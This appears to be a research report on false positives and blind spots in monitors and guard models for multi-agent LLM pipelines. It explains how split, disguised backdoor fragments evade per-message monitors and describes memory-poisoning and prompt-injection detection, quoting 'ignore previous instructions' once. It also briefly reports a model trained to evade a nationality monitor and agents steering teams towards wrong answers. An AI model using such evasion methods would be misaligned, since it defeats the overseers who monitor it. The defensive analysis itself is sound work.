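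It is harder to say how large e is in a real pipeline. Since D − F can't exceed e, any classifier's measured D − F is a minimum for e on its test set, apart from sampling error. Gemma's results on Gosmar and Dahl's synthetic messages, 83.8% detection and 11.4% false positives, imply an e of at least 0.72 on that set. For the Horizon-Labs detector that Liu ran on tool outputs, the minimum is 0.81 on one benchmark and 0.99 on the other. So standard injections in tool outputs look different from clean outputs, and a screen that reads one item at a time can often tell them apart. The limit matters more for attacks that look like normal commands.

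A poor result doesn't show that e is small, because a weak classifier may have missed the differences. For the same reason, the published false-positive rates alone don't show how many of the errors were unavoidable.

### The observability boundary

In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) use the same inequality to explain missed attacks. They study distributed backdoors, in which an attacker splits a harmful program into fragments and hides each one in a different agent's message. The last agent reassembles the program and runs it, so a monitor that checks the messages one at a time never checks the whole program.

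Hu and Wang use the term "observability boundary" for the limit that a monitor can catch only what its view allows it to distinguish from benign traffic. They separate two conditions. An attack is "locally benign", and so a genuine split attack, if each fragment is harmless in the monitor's view and only the assembled program does harm. It is "ε-locally indistinguishable" if, at each position in the sequence, the total variation distance between the distributions of attack fragments and benign messages is at most ε. The second condition defeats the monitor because the detection rate per fragment can then exceed the false-positive rate by at most ε.

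Splitting an attack into fragments hid it from one injection detector only when each fragment was also disguised as ordinary text. Hu and Wang tested the detector that comes with AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.84 on crudely split attacks but about 0.50 on disguised ones. The disguised fragments got nearly the same scores as real benign outputs (0.046 and 0.049), and joining them into one long text didn't improve detection.

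In most of these tests, Hu and Wang hold the false-positive rate at 5% and report the attacks that get through. If an operator fixes the detection rate instead, the inequality sets a minimum false-positive rate. When ε is 0.05, a classifier with a 5% false-positive rate can detect at most 10% of the fragments, and one that has to detect 90% of them must flag at least 85% of the benign messages.

Total variation distance is also symmetric, so the limit is the same whether attackers imitate legitimate messages, as in the distributed backdoors, or legitimate messages happen to resemble attacks, as with the request to drop the staging copy.

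Hu and Wang measured false alarms for a monitor that reads all the fragments together, rather than one message at a time, and looks for signs of program code in the combined text. On benign coding work that used the same software libraries as the attack, it rated the legitimate code as more suspicious than the attack, with an AUROC of 0.090. To catch 95% of the attacks, it would have had to flag 96% of the benign cases. A second monitor, which was given the attacker's encoding scheme and decoded the fragments first, separated attacks from benign work perfectly.

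That second monitor is a benchmark for what is possible, because a real defender wouldn't know the encoding in advance. In one test it blocked all 50 attacks, while a monitor that saw every fragment but couldn't decode them blocked none. The inequality holds for any kind of attack, but these experiments mainly cover one family of data-stealing programs split into three fragments.

*SwarmReconGuard* (2026), which deals with groups of agents that probe a web service while each looks harmless, lists four responses to this limit. A defender can look for a difference in the visible traffic, add context such as stronger authorisation, reveal less to the agents, or accept that some attacks will succeed. For an operator whose legitimate commands look like attacks, adding context is the most direct way to cut false positives while still detecting attacks.

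### A judge that never sees the task

In ORBIT, for example, Hagag and colleagues' single-message prompt includes only the agent's name and the text of the message or, for a tool call, the tool's name and arguments.

The prompt then lists signs of an attack for the judge to look for, which vary with the kind of attack the operator expects. Several signs on the lists for compromised agents and for instructions hidden in outside data depend on facts the prompt doesn't supply.

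| Sign of an attack | What the judge would have to know |
|---|---|
| "requests to deviate from the assigned task" | The assigned task |
| "pressure to perform actions the agent wouldn't normally take" | What the agent normally does |
| An attempt to gain unauthorised control | Who is allowed to give the agent orders |
| Commands inside data from tools, files or web pages | Which parts of the message came from such a source |

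If the operator doesn't specify an attack, the judge gets a general list of five signs. Some of them, such as an attempt to override system instructions, can be visible in a message's wording alone. The fifth is "Actions that deviate from the agent's assigned task", but the prompt doesn't include the task.

Message 1 is the user's genuine request to export one table and drop another. Whether this departs from the executor's task depends on the task, which the message alone does not show. A careful judge would have to rate the message uncertain, and ORBIT's default threshold blocks uncertain messages. A less careful judge would guess from how dangerous the command sounds. Both approaches put legitimate privileged commands at a disadvantage.

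It isn't clear how many of ORBIT's false blocks came about this way, because Hagag and colleagues count them in their threshold tests without sorting them by cause. The judge might also infer the task from the message itself, especially in coding work, where the purpose of a file change is often obvious. ORBIT's stateful auditor may not solve the problem, because its prompt doesn't include the task either. The judge sees the task only if the monitored agent restated it in an earlier message.

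*SpanGuard* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides a tool's output into fragments and screens each one separately, but the judge's prompt also includes the user's request, the tool call that produced the output and the field in which the fragment appeared. The judge first checks whether the fragment tells the assistant to do something and, if so, whether the user's task authorises it. Names, amounts and other data are not instructions, so the judge allows them even if they look unrelated to the task. It allows an outsider's instruction only to the extent that the user delegated the decision.

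This prompt would separate the two database messages if it had the user's original request and the origin of each command. Both messages are instructions, so the first question wouldn't help. It often wouldn't help with messages between agents, since a planner's job is to give instructions. The second question would clear the command the user asked for and flag the planted one.

In Wang and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, 18.33% of attacks succeeded when the judge had to decide directly whether a fragment was an injection. When the judge answered two questions instead, 0.83% succeeded, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 87.5% to 85.0%.

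### When more information makes a judge worse

In theory, adding context to a message can raise e but never lower it. An ideal judge can ignore the context and use any rule it could have used on the message alone.

Real classifiers don't reliably ignore what they should. When Liu gave the user's request to a small injection detector called Sheltron, its AUROC on one benchmark rose from 0.86 to 0.91. But the detector also wrongly flagged more clean tool outputs. On AgentDojo the share rose from 10.6% to 26.0%, and on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, it jumped from 4.4% to 69.7%. A higher threshold would not have fixed this. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the detection rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. The detector ranked items better overall but caught fewer attacks at the low false-positive rate an operator needs.

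The user's request was more useful to general-purpose models. Liu also gave it to two of these models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, acting as judges. They detected between 54% and 78% of injections at a 1% false positive rate, but the best dedicated detectors still did better.

Irrelevant text can change a verdict too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added harmless documents to the input of safety classifiers, as happens when a system looks up background material for a model. With five documents, the classifiers changed their verdicts on about 14% of safe queries. Most changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", so the false-positive rate fell. But the documents also made unsafe content harder to catch, which an operator who measured only false positives would have missed.

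Sometimes context improves detection but slightly reduces how much legitimate work the agent completes. When Wang and colleagues gave their judge the source of each fragment, successful attacks fell from 3.65% to 0.32%, but the agent completed 70.53% of ordinary tasks, down from 73.68%. These completion rates fit a set of 95 tasks, in which case the difference is three tasks and could be chance.

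A cue can also make a model more or less willing to act without improving its judgement. Zhu and colleagues gave agents two versions of a task that looked identical, but a claim was true in one and false in the other. Adding an authenticated source with delegated authority made Claude Sonnet 5 choose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often in the false version, with a similar increase in the true version. In a separate experiment, a verified identity made Nemotron choose the action less often whether or not the claim was true. These models were deciding whether to act, not screening messages. But if a "verified" label similarly made a judge more willing to pass both safe and harmful messages, the judge would produce fewer false positives and miss more attacks.

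In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) measured how far nine language models fell short of the theoretical limit when judging whether an assistant had leaked one customer's data to another. Xu constructed the responses so that the total variation distance, e, between clean and leaking ones was known exactly. Xu scored the models on balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of benign items passed, which has a theoretical limit of ½ + e/2.

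With e at 0, the best possible accuracy was 50%, and all nine models came close to it. With e at 1, perfect accuracy was possible because the leaked value was the wrong kind for its field, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program achieved it, but the models averaged only 60.9%. Telling them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average to 83.8%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current ones might need less help.

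The instructions affected accuracy even when the models had the correct value. In another test, Xu gave them the customer's true stored value, and average accuracy was only 68.2%. When the prompt also included an explicit rule for comparing that value with the response, all six models scored 100%.

Extra information can cause false alarms if the rule for using it is badly chosen. Xu had models compare a response with a second response to the same request, generated after changing another customer's data. When the models compared only the field the user asked for, they flagged 0.9% of clean traffic but missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the response. When they looked for any difference, they caught 90.4% of those leaks but flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, because harmless rewording also counted as a difference.

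Adding the user's request to the judge's prompt may therefore not be enough for the database pipeline. The prompt should also tell the judge to check whether the request covers the export, whether it covers the deletion, and whether the tables are the same.

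## Why normal agent traffic resembles an attack

A developer can use a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text, instead of prompting a general-purpose judge. The best-known ones were trained on people's chats with assistants and on attacks on those assistants. Legitimate messages between agents can look more like the attacks than like the chats.

### How guard models learn what to flag

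Some guard models are trained to detect a fixed list of harms. According to its model card, Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* is an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to classify users' prompts and assistants' replies, using a hazard list from the industry group MLCommons. According to the mozilla.ai guide *Llama Guard*, each call puts the prompt, and optionally the reply, into a template with 14 categories, from violent crimes to abuse of a code interpreter. The model then writes "safe", or it writes "unsafe" and lists the codes of the violated categories.

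Other guard models learn from examples of attacks. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, from July 2024, is a much smaller classifier trained on a large corpus of jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's safety rules) and prompt injections. The sample injection on Meta's model page includes the request "make sure to recommend this product over all others". The request is polite and contains nothing dangerous, but it counts as an injection because it puts an instruction where there should be only data.

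Meta has since replaced both models. Its developer page for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which comes in two sizes, 86 million and 22 million parameters, also lists Llama Guard 4. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Prompt Guard 2 came out in April 2025 and was still the current release in mid-2026. Meta also has a toolkit for agents, LlamaFirewall, which combines guard models with custom scanners that developers can write as text patterns or prompts. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues report that Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production.

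Guards trained on a list of harms tend to miss violations rather than raise false alarms. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guard models on safety rules from eight fields and found that they often erred in this direction. Llama Guard 4 caught 55% to 60% of the violations in social media but only 4% of those based on the EU's AI Act. A harm-list guard may therefore pass most agent traffic because it has little to do with the listed harms. Detectors trained on injections are more likely to flag agent traffic.

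### Commands as a warning sign

A product page or a weather report has no reason to give orders to the assistant reading it, so a command inside such data is good evidence of an attack. In a pipeline, agents delegate work by sending one another commands. These invented messages would all be routine in the database pipeline:

| Legitimate message | What it resembles |
|---|---|
| "Drop the staging copy when the export finishes." | A destructive command |
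| "The import key is in /srv/keys/import.json. Use it for this job." | An attempt to steal credentials |
| A JSON record with a field called "instructions" | Orders hidden in a tool's output |
| "The page says 'ignore previous instructions'. I skipped it." | A prompt injection |
| "The user has approved this, so don't ask again." | A forged approval |

A detector that has learned "commands inside data are suspicious" could flag any of them.

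Training on attacks can teach models other misleading cues. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to reject attacks also rejected harmless text because of its position in the prompt. When a harmless task came late in the prompt, where injected text often appears, the rejection rate rose from below 10% to as much as 90%. Strings common in attack data had a similar effect.

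In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a detector depends on having seen similar text before. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 18 datasets of attacks and benign text. Several of these datasets contain only attacks or only benign text, so a classifier can score well by recognising which dataset a text comes from. To test for this, Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training only on the others.

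The results for the Enron corpus, a collection of business emails, are the most relevant to agent traffic because business emails, like agent messages, are full of requests from one colleague to another. When the training data included Enron emails, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of 4,000 other Enron emails. Without any Enron emails in its training data, it wrongly flagged 17.4% of a sample of 10,000. The samples differ, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase. When the training data left out Dolly, a dataset of ordinary questions and instructions for an assistant, the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.4% of it, presumably because the other datasets contained plenty of similar text.

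It isn't clear which cues caused the errors. Fomin identified features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but removing them barely changed the results.

These experiments used emails and chat prompts, so the most direct evidence about agents is still Liu's finding that one of ProtectAI's detectors flagged benign tool outputs far more often than ordinary text.

### A question that flagged every command

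A test in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) isolates the effect of commands. Some assistants carry a list of notes from one conversation to the next, and an attacker can try to plant an instruction in it. The test used Jev, a classifier that takes a text and a yes-or-no question and returns a probability, and flagged any list that scored at least 0.5.

The first question was whether the list showed signs of prompt injection. A "yes" covered any instruction aimed at the agent itself, such as how to format its output or what to do in future tasks. The question correctly separated all 104 infected lists from all 104 lists of ordinary facts about users, but none of those facts were phrased as commands.

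The researchers then added harmless commands to 24 ordinary lists. Eight lists got the user's own standing rules, such as always confirming the total before ordering, eight got the assistant's reminders to itself, and eight got formatting preferences. Jev flagged all 24, with scores from 0.61 to 0.96. Some of the subtler attacks scored in the same range, so a higher threshold would have let them through.

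The second question was whether the instructions appeared to come from someone other than the user. Signs included serving a third party's interests, claiming authority without saying where it came from, and asking the agent to pass on copies of the text.

| Lists of notes | Flagged by the first question | Flagged by the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, main attack template (104) | 104 | 104 |
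| Infected, twelve other styles (12) | 11 | 11 |
| Ordinary facts (104) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless commands (24) | 24 | 4 |

The new question cut false positives from 24 to 4 without reducing detection of these attacks. All the user's rules and formatting preferences passed. The four remaining errors were data-handling checklists, such as "archive chat logs weekly", so they must have come from the eight self-reminders, half of which Jev still flagged. An instruction to copy chat logs somewhere every week resembles one a data thief would plant.

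With only 24 notes in the sample and 4 errors, the true false-positive rate for such notes could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 37%. The researchers also rewrote the question after seeing the errors and tested it on the same notes, so the new wording might do worse on others.

The second question also relies on clues in the text. A note that begins "User asked me to" attributes the request to the user, but an attacker can write those words too. In a pipeline, the question would need further changes, because the executor's orders come from the planner rather than the user. A developer could ask whether the order serves the user's task, but the classifier would then have to see the task.

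### Formats that guard models cannot read

A guard model can judge an agent message only if the message fits the model's input format. Fomin tried to test two of Meta's guards on InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides attacks in tool responses. Each sample contains a system message, a user's request, the assistant's tool call, the tool's response and a schema that defines the available tools.

Neither guard could take this input unchanged. Llama Guard 3 accepts only alternating user and assistant messages, so it has no place for a tool's response. Prompt Guard 2 reads plain text and can't process tool schemas. Fomin considers this a limit of the models' design as well as a gap in their training data.

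A developer can get around the problem by converting the whole exchange to plain text with speaker labels, as Fomin did for two other detectors. But a guard that supports only user and assistant roles would have to treat the planner's order to the executor as one or the other. If the developer presents it as a user's prompt, the guard classifies "drop the staging copy" as if a person had typed it into a chat.

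Fomin ran Prompt Guard 2 on long messages in chunks of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and kept each message's highest score. With this method, one suspicious-looking chunk is enough to flag a long research report, even if the rest is harmless.

False positives were rare on text that both guards could read. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.4% of the benign items but caught only 37.3% of the injections hidden in data. Llama Guard 3 flagged 3.0% of the benign items and caught only 27.4% of the injections. The benign items were emails and prompts for an assistant, so these low false positive rates may not carry over to agent messages.

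### Guard models on records of agents at work

A model's ability to read structured data seems to matter more for screening agent traffic than its resistance to jailbreaks. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose language models and 7 specialised guards on TraceSafe-Bench, a set of more than 1,000 sequences of tool calls covering 12 kinds of risk, including injections, privacy leaks, hallucinations and mismatched interfaces.

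The models' performance correlated strongly (0.79) with their scores on structured-data benchmarks, such as reading JSON, a common format for tool calls, but had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks. General-purpose models consistently beat the specialised guards, and a model's architecture mattered more than its size. Longer sequences didn't reduce accuracy, and the models did better in later steps, when they could judge what the agent had done instead of relying on the definitions of its tools.

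The correlation suggests that a high score on jailbreak tests is a poor reason to choose a guard for agent traffic. But a correlation across at most 20 models doesn't prove that teaching a guard to read JSON would improve it.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on agents that nobody had attacked. Its main test has 136 safe runs and 400 in which the agent made a risky mistake, such as inventing a hotel's address after the lookup failed. The guards read whole runs, which averaged 24 steps, and used their developers' prompts. The rates below are taken from the published results or calculated from the accuracy and F1 scores.

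| Judge | Risky runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B | 95.8% | 92.6% |
| AgentDoG-Llama-8B | 91.5% | 86.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 80.5% | 74.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 1.3% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.0% | 15.4% |
| Human reviewers | 94.5% | 11.0% |

All six guards flagged safe runs almost as often as risky ones. The three built to moderate content passed nearly everything, as expected, since the harms they screen for don't include invented addresses. AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, which were built for agents, flagged most of the safe runs. The false positives in this test came mainly from these agent guards, so unfamiliarity with agent traffic can't fully explain them.

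The comparison with general-purpose models isn't quite fair, because their prompt described the format of the runs and five kinds of mistake, while the guards used their usual instructions. Wang and colleagues point out that the guards might do better after adaptation. The guards' ranking also depends on the data. On another 60 runs, reconstructed from problems and normal work in real offices, ShieldAgent did about as well as GPT-5.5, the best general-purpose model on those runs.

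### Retraining and rewording

Retraining a guard on agent traffic can correct what it has learned about normal messages. The training examples need to include legitimate messages that look like malicious ones, or the guard may learn the same misleading cues again. *UniGuard* (2026) uses multi-agent records covering nine kinds of failure, with safe and unsafe examples of each. The category for acting without adequate approval has 80 safe records and 68 unsafe ones, so the topic alone doesn't show whether a record is safe. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a guard that judges each tool call before the agent runs it.

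Fomin's results for the Enron emails suggest that retraining works best when the examples come from the traffic the guard will screen. Seven standard techniques for helping a classifier handle unfamiliar data changed average accuracy on the datasets left out of training by only −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points. An operator would therefore benefit from collecting legitimate messages from its own pipeline, and new ones when the agents' roles or message formats change.

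Rewording the question is cheaper, but it works only with a model that takes instructions. A small classifier such as Prompt Guard has no question to reword. Fomin also tried four prompts with Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, on injections hidden in data and on benign text:

| Prompt | Injections caught | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names this kind of injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
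| Gives three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Assigns the role of "security analyst" | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the kind of attack improved both the detection rate and the false positive rate. The "security analyst" prompt caught the most injections, but it also flagged 91.1% of the benign emails from one dataset. An operator who chose a prompt by detection rate alone would have picked the worst one for legitimate traffic.

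A classifier can't distinguish harmless traffic from an attack if it doesn't receive the fact that separates them. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that examines the order of an agent's operations. It flagged every harmless session in which the agent looked up stored information, such as a deadline, and then emailed its team, whether the agent looked up one fact or five. An agent tricked into sending data to an attacker performs the same two operations. Only the recipient's address differs, and the detector ignores addresses by design. Training it on more examples of these operations would not separate the two cases. It would need the address and information about who was supposed to receive the email.

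Likewise, no classifier that sees only one message can do better than chance at telling apart the two identical database commands. "Archive chat logs weekly" can be equally ambiguous. It could be a routine reminder about an archive the user set up, or part of a theft that sends the logs to a destination an attacker chose. A classifier can distinguish the two only if it has information about where the logs are going or who asked for them.

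## When an honest error looks like an attack

In message 3 of the database example, the researcher has misread release notes and wrongly tells the executor that the import script no longer needs its signature check. An attacker who wanted the executor to import a forged file, which the check would reject, could edit a copy of the release notes to say that the check is no longer necessary. The researcher would then report accurately what the notes said. As with messages 1 and 2, the sender and the wording would be the same in both cases, so a single-turn classifier couldn't tell the error from the attack.

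The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) says agents' hallucinations often arise spontaneously inside the agent, whereas a planted falsehood comes from outside. The message's tone doesn't help tell the two apart either, since Gosmar and Dahl note that models state unsupported claims as confidently as correct ones.

### Three questions behind one score

A single malice score can combine three questions: whether the statement is false, whether believing it would do harm, and whether anyone intended it to mislead. The answers can differ, as these invented messages to the executor show.

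| Message and background | False? | Harmful if believed? | Intended to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The signature check is unnecessary." The researcher misread the notes. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same words, but an attacker edited the notes. | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the attacker |
| "The update came out on Tuesday." It came out on Wednesday, and nothing depends on the date. | Yes | No | No |
| "The check hasn't rejected a file all year." A compromised researcher wants it removed. | No | Yes | Yes |

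Each question needs its own evidence. The release notes would settle whether the check is still necessary. The harm depends on what the executor does next and whether the pipeline ever imports outside files. Intent depends on what the researcher, or someone earlier in the chain, knew and wanted.

Intent is hard to establish even for researchers who can run a model as often as they like. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome. They exclude mistakes, hallucinations and known falsehoods told without deceptive intent. Labelling an example therefore requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, and they think there may be no definite answer about either for current language models.

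One example is a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The summaries alone don't show whether this was a plan to conceal information or just a habit that training had reinforced.

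*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) avoids the question of intent by looking for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model making them believes are false. In one test, two specially trained models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying, so the text could not distinguish them. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

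A classifier that reads only messages can't access those activations. Even a perfect probe of this kind would miss the edited release notes, because the researcher believes the planted claim as sincerely as it would believe its own misreading.

### Should an error count as an attack?

Gosmar and Dahl label hallucinations as attacks, and Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, use an even broader definition. Their system decides which points in a multi-agent run to audit when the budget is too small to audit them all. They call an agent "malicious" if it produces corrupted information that may mislead agents further along, and state that the term "does not require intentional behavior". The cause can be a hallucination, a tool error, a misleading document or a compromised agent. There is a good case for such a broad label. If the executor removes the signature check, the database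 is equally exposed whatever the researcher's motive. The classifier also doesn't have to judge intent, for which it has no evidence. And if the system let apparently honest mistakes through, attackers would have a reason to make their lies look like mistakes.

The case against flagging an honest error depends on what happens after the flag. Gosmar and Dahl's prototype silently drops all messages from a quarantined agent. If it quarantined the honest researcher, the pipeline would lose the researcher's accurate reports too, and someone might waste time looking for an attacker. Quarantine would also be a poor response to the edited notes, since a replacement researcher would read the same file.

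Removing an agent can lower a team's accuracy even when the agent really is malicious. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared removing a malicious agent that steers its team towards inferior answers with reminding it of its role and task. Removal raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several settings on knowledge and arithmetic tasks. On a coding test, removal lowered accuracy in every team structure, while reminders raised it by 2 to 4 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that the coding teams needed the extra member.

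BRA-Audit's response suits its broad definition better. When an audit finds a problem, the system stops the affected information from spreading, rolls back the work that depended on it, then reruns and re-audits that work. In a benchmark of coordination tasks, attacks cut the average score from 0.82 to 0.44, and BRA-Audit brought it back to 0.82. A second run might also correct a random misreading, but it would probably repeat a claim that came from edited notes.

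Giving errors and attacks the same label does little damage if every flag leads to a check and a correction, but much more if flags lead to quarantine.

A system could also choose its response by the type of problem. Gosmar and Dahl's detector has a separate score for hallucination, and their prototype's output format has a field for a suggested correction. But the models were worse at naming the type of attack than at detecting one. Gemma assigned only 8 of the 50 identity attacks to the right category and labeled most of the others prompt injections. Gosmar and Dahl conclude that the category labels would need to be more reliable before a system used them to choose a response.

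### Relabelling Gemma's results

Gemma's false-positive rate depends heavily on the choice of label. Of the 100 hallucination items in Gosmar and Dahl's test, 40 are incorrect statements, 30 are unsupported statements and 30 are prompts written to make another agent fabricate something. One can reasonably count the prompts as attacks even if honest errors are not, but all 70 statements could be honest errors.

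Gemma flagged 68 of the 100 items, but Gosmar and Dahl don't report how many of those were statements. The number could be anywhere from 38, if Gemma flagged all 30 prompts, to 68, if it flagged none of them. Counting the statements as benign adds 38 to 68 false positives to the original 57 and raises the number of benign messages from 500 to 570.

| | Original labels | Statements benign, all prompts flagged | Statements benign, no prompts flagged |
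|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 11.4% (57 of 500) | 16.7% (95 of 570) | 21.9% (125 of 570) |
| Detection rate | 83.8% (419 of 500) | 88.6% (381 of 430) | 81.6% (351 of 430) |
| Precision | 88.0% | 80.0% | 73.7% |

Gemma's verdicts are the same in every column. The labels alone could almost double the false-positive rate, and they might raise or lower the detection rate.

These rates also depend on how often honest agents make mistakes. After relabelling, the 70 statements make up 12% of the benign messages. If they made up 5%, and Gemma still flagged each kind of message at the same rate, its overall false-positive rate would be between 13.5% and 15.7%.

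The relabelled figures don't establish Gemma's true error rate, because nobody can say whether the 70 synthetic statements are honest. The benign half of the test includes 40 correct statements, so the test can show whether a model distinguishes true claims from false ones, but not whether it distinguishes honest errors from lies.

Gemma also had to judge the statements using only its own knowledge. That can work for a claim about the height of the Eiffel Tower, but it is much less likely to work for one about a company's import script.

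### Honest agents that stand out

Another approach looks for agents whose messages differ from everyone else's. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns each agent's reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It combines these with summaries of the neighbouring agents' replies and of the whole group's, then gives the highest scores to the agents that differ most. The system cuts the links from the agents it flags, so their messages no longer reach the rest. BlindGuard compares a whole round of replies, so it isn't a single-turn classifier, but it also flags honest agents for how their messages look.

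In one example, agents worked out the chance that a student called Marcus would have to turn in his homework. Some honest agents did a short probability calculation. Others added an assumption, such as a 50% chance that a substitute teacher would collect the homework, or set out their answer in an unusual format. Such differences could make an honest agent an outlier. Some malicious agents escaped detection by staying on topic and adding plausible caveats, for instance that the teacher's mood matters. Miao and colleagues don't report how often honest agents were wrongly flagged or malicious ones were missed.

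In a second example, every message in the group passed through one central agent. BlindGuard flagged that agent, although it was honest. Cutting its outgoing links happened to stop a compromised agent at the edge from spreading a wrong answer, because the other agents had no direct links to one another. This false positive looks like a success if the measure is whether the attack spread.

Many of BlindGuard's potential false positives come from flagging a fixed number of agents. Every attack test had exactly three compromised agents, and BlindGuard flagged the three agents with the highest scores. In a group with no compromised agents, that rule would flag three honest ones every time. Miao and colleagues also tried a score threshold, which doesn't have to flag anyone, but they report only its performance under attack.

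BlindGuard reports almost no effect from its defence on groups that were not under attack. Accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 90.0% on one set of questions, compared with 90.0% without a defence, and remained at 100% on another. All the agents answered the same multiple-choice questions, so a group could lose several honest members and still reach the right answer. The database pipeline, however, has only one researcher. Its planner, researcher and executor do different jobs, so their messages should differ even when nothing is wrong.

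### How an uncorrected error spreads

Honest errors still need to be caught, because later agents build on them. Singh and Pawar studied this in *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), using a pipeline of agents that writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency without seeing the filings.

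In one illustration, the researcher agent gives a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain problems, and the reviewer approves the report as well reasoned. None of the agents lied, but the final report contains a false figure, a false trend and an explanation for an increase that didn't happen.

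To measure the effect, Singh and Pawar used 140 financial questions and had a script alter 346 figures after the researcher had finished. The script changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. Singh and Pawar call the altered figures hallucinations and stress that the problem can arise without an adversary. But the script planted these figures much as an attacker would, and the later agents had no way to tell planted figures from hallucinated ones.

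GPT-4o, acting as a judge without access to the filings, detected 72.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. Singh and Pawar don't report how many correct figures it flagged, so its 72.0% detection rate could have come with many false positives.

Plausible errors were the hardest to catch. Four other models judged the researcher's output, and their overall detection rates ranged from 51.4% to 87.0%. They caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages, but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A cost figure for a large company can be 15% too high and still look plausible.

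In another experiment, Singh and Pawar put a gate at each handoff. The gates were ordinary software that compared numbers with known reference values and passed corrections to the next agent. They caught fewer errors at each successive handoff:

| Handoff | Errors caught | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Analyst to writer | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Writer to reviewer | 10.7% | 89.3% |

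Singh and Pawar overstate what the gates show when they interpret the rising escape probabilities as evidence that errors become almost impossible to recover once they are part of a narrative. The confidence intervals imply that each percentage is a share of all 346 errors, but only about a quarter of the errors were still in the text by the last handoff. The 89.3% therefore includes many errors that had already disappeared. GPT-4o's falling detection rate is better evidence that errors become harder to spot, because nobody was correcting them in that experiment.

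The case for checking early is still strong. The first gate caught 261 errors, and the other two caught only five more. With no gates, 60.7% of the errors reached the final report, compared with 16.2% with all three. With a single check at the end, 58.4% remained, though Singh and Pawar designed that check to detect errors without correcting them.

Only one of the gates' 266 interventions rejected a correct value. Singh and Pawar call this a false-positive rate of 0.4%, but it is a share of interventions, so it corresponds to a precision of 99.6%. A real pipeline would also have to find the reference values in its source documents.

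Even a justified intervention can leave a gap in the report. In 87 of the 266 cases, the gate removed an incorrect figure but the next agent didn't use the correction. The average quality score was 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the check at the end. The score measured internal consistency rather than accuracy, so a fluent report based on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

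The gates checked only whether a figure was false. They could correct most of the errors without any judgement about intent.

### What could separate an error from a lie

An operator may still need to know whether somebody is attacking the pipeline. They can find evidence by checking whether the error repeats, whether it benefits anyone, how the sender responds to correction, and the source itself, but most of this evidence lies outside any single message.

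Repetition by itself is weak evidence of an attack. An attacker may repeat a false claim until some agent acts on it, but an honest agent may repeat its own mistake because the mistake is still in its context. Gosmar and Dahl's behavioural check caught every test conversation in which an attacker probed repeatedly, but it also flagged 25 benign conversations, all of which contained legitimate repeated questions. They recommend using such a check to inform another judge rather than to decide a case.

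A false claim is more likely to be planted if it would benefit someone, but one such claim is rarely enough to distinguish an attack from an honest error. Suppose that 1% of the false claims in a pipeline are planted, that 90% of planted claims would weaken security, and that 10% of honest errors would do the same. Among 1,000 false claims, 9 planted ones and 99 honest ones would weaken security. A false claim that the signature check is unnecessary would therefore have about an 8% chance of being planted. Several such claims in a row could raise that probability, unless they all came from the same mistake.

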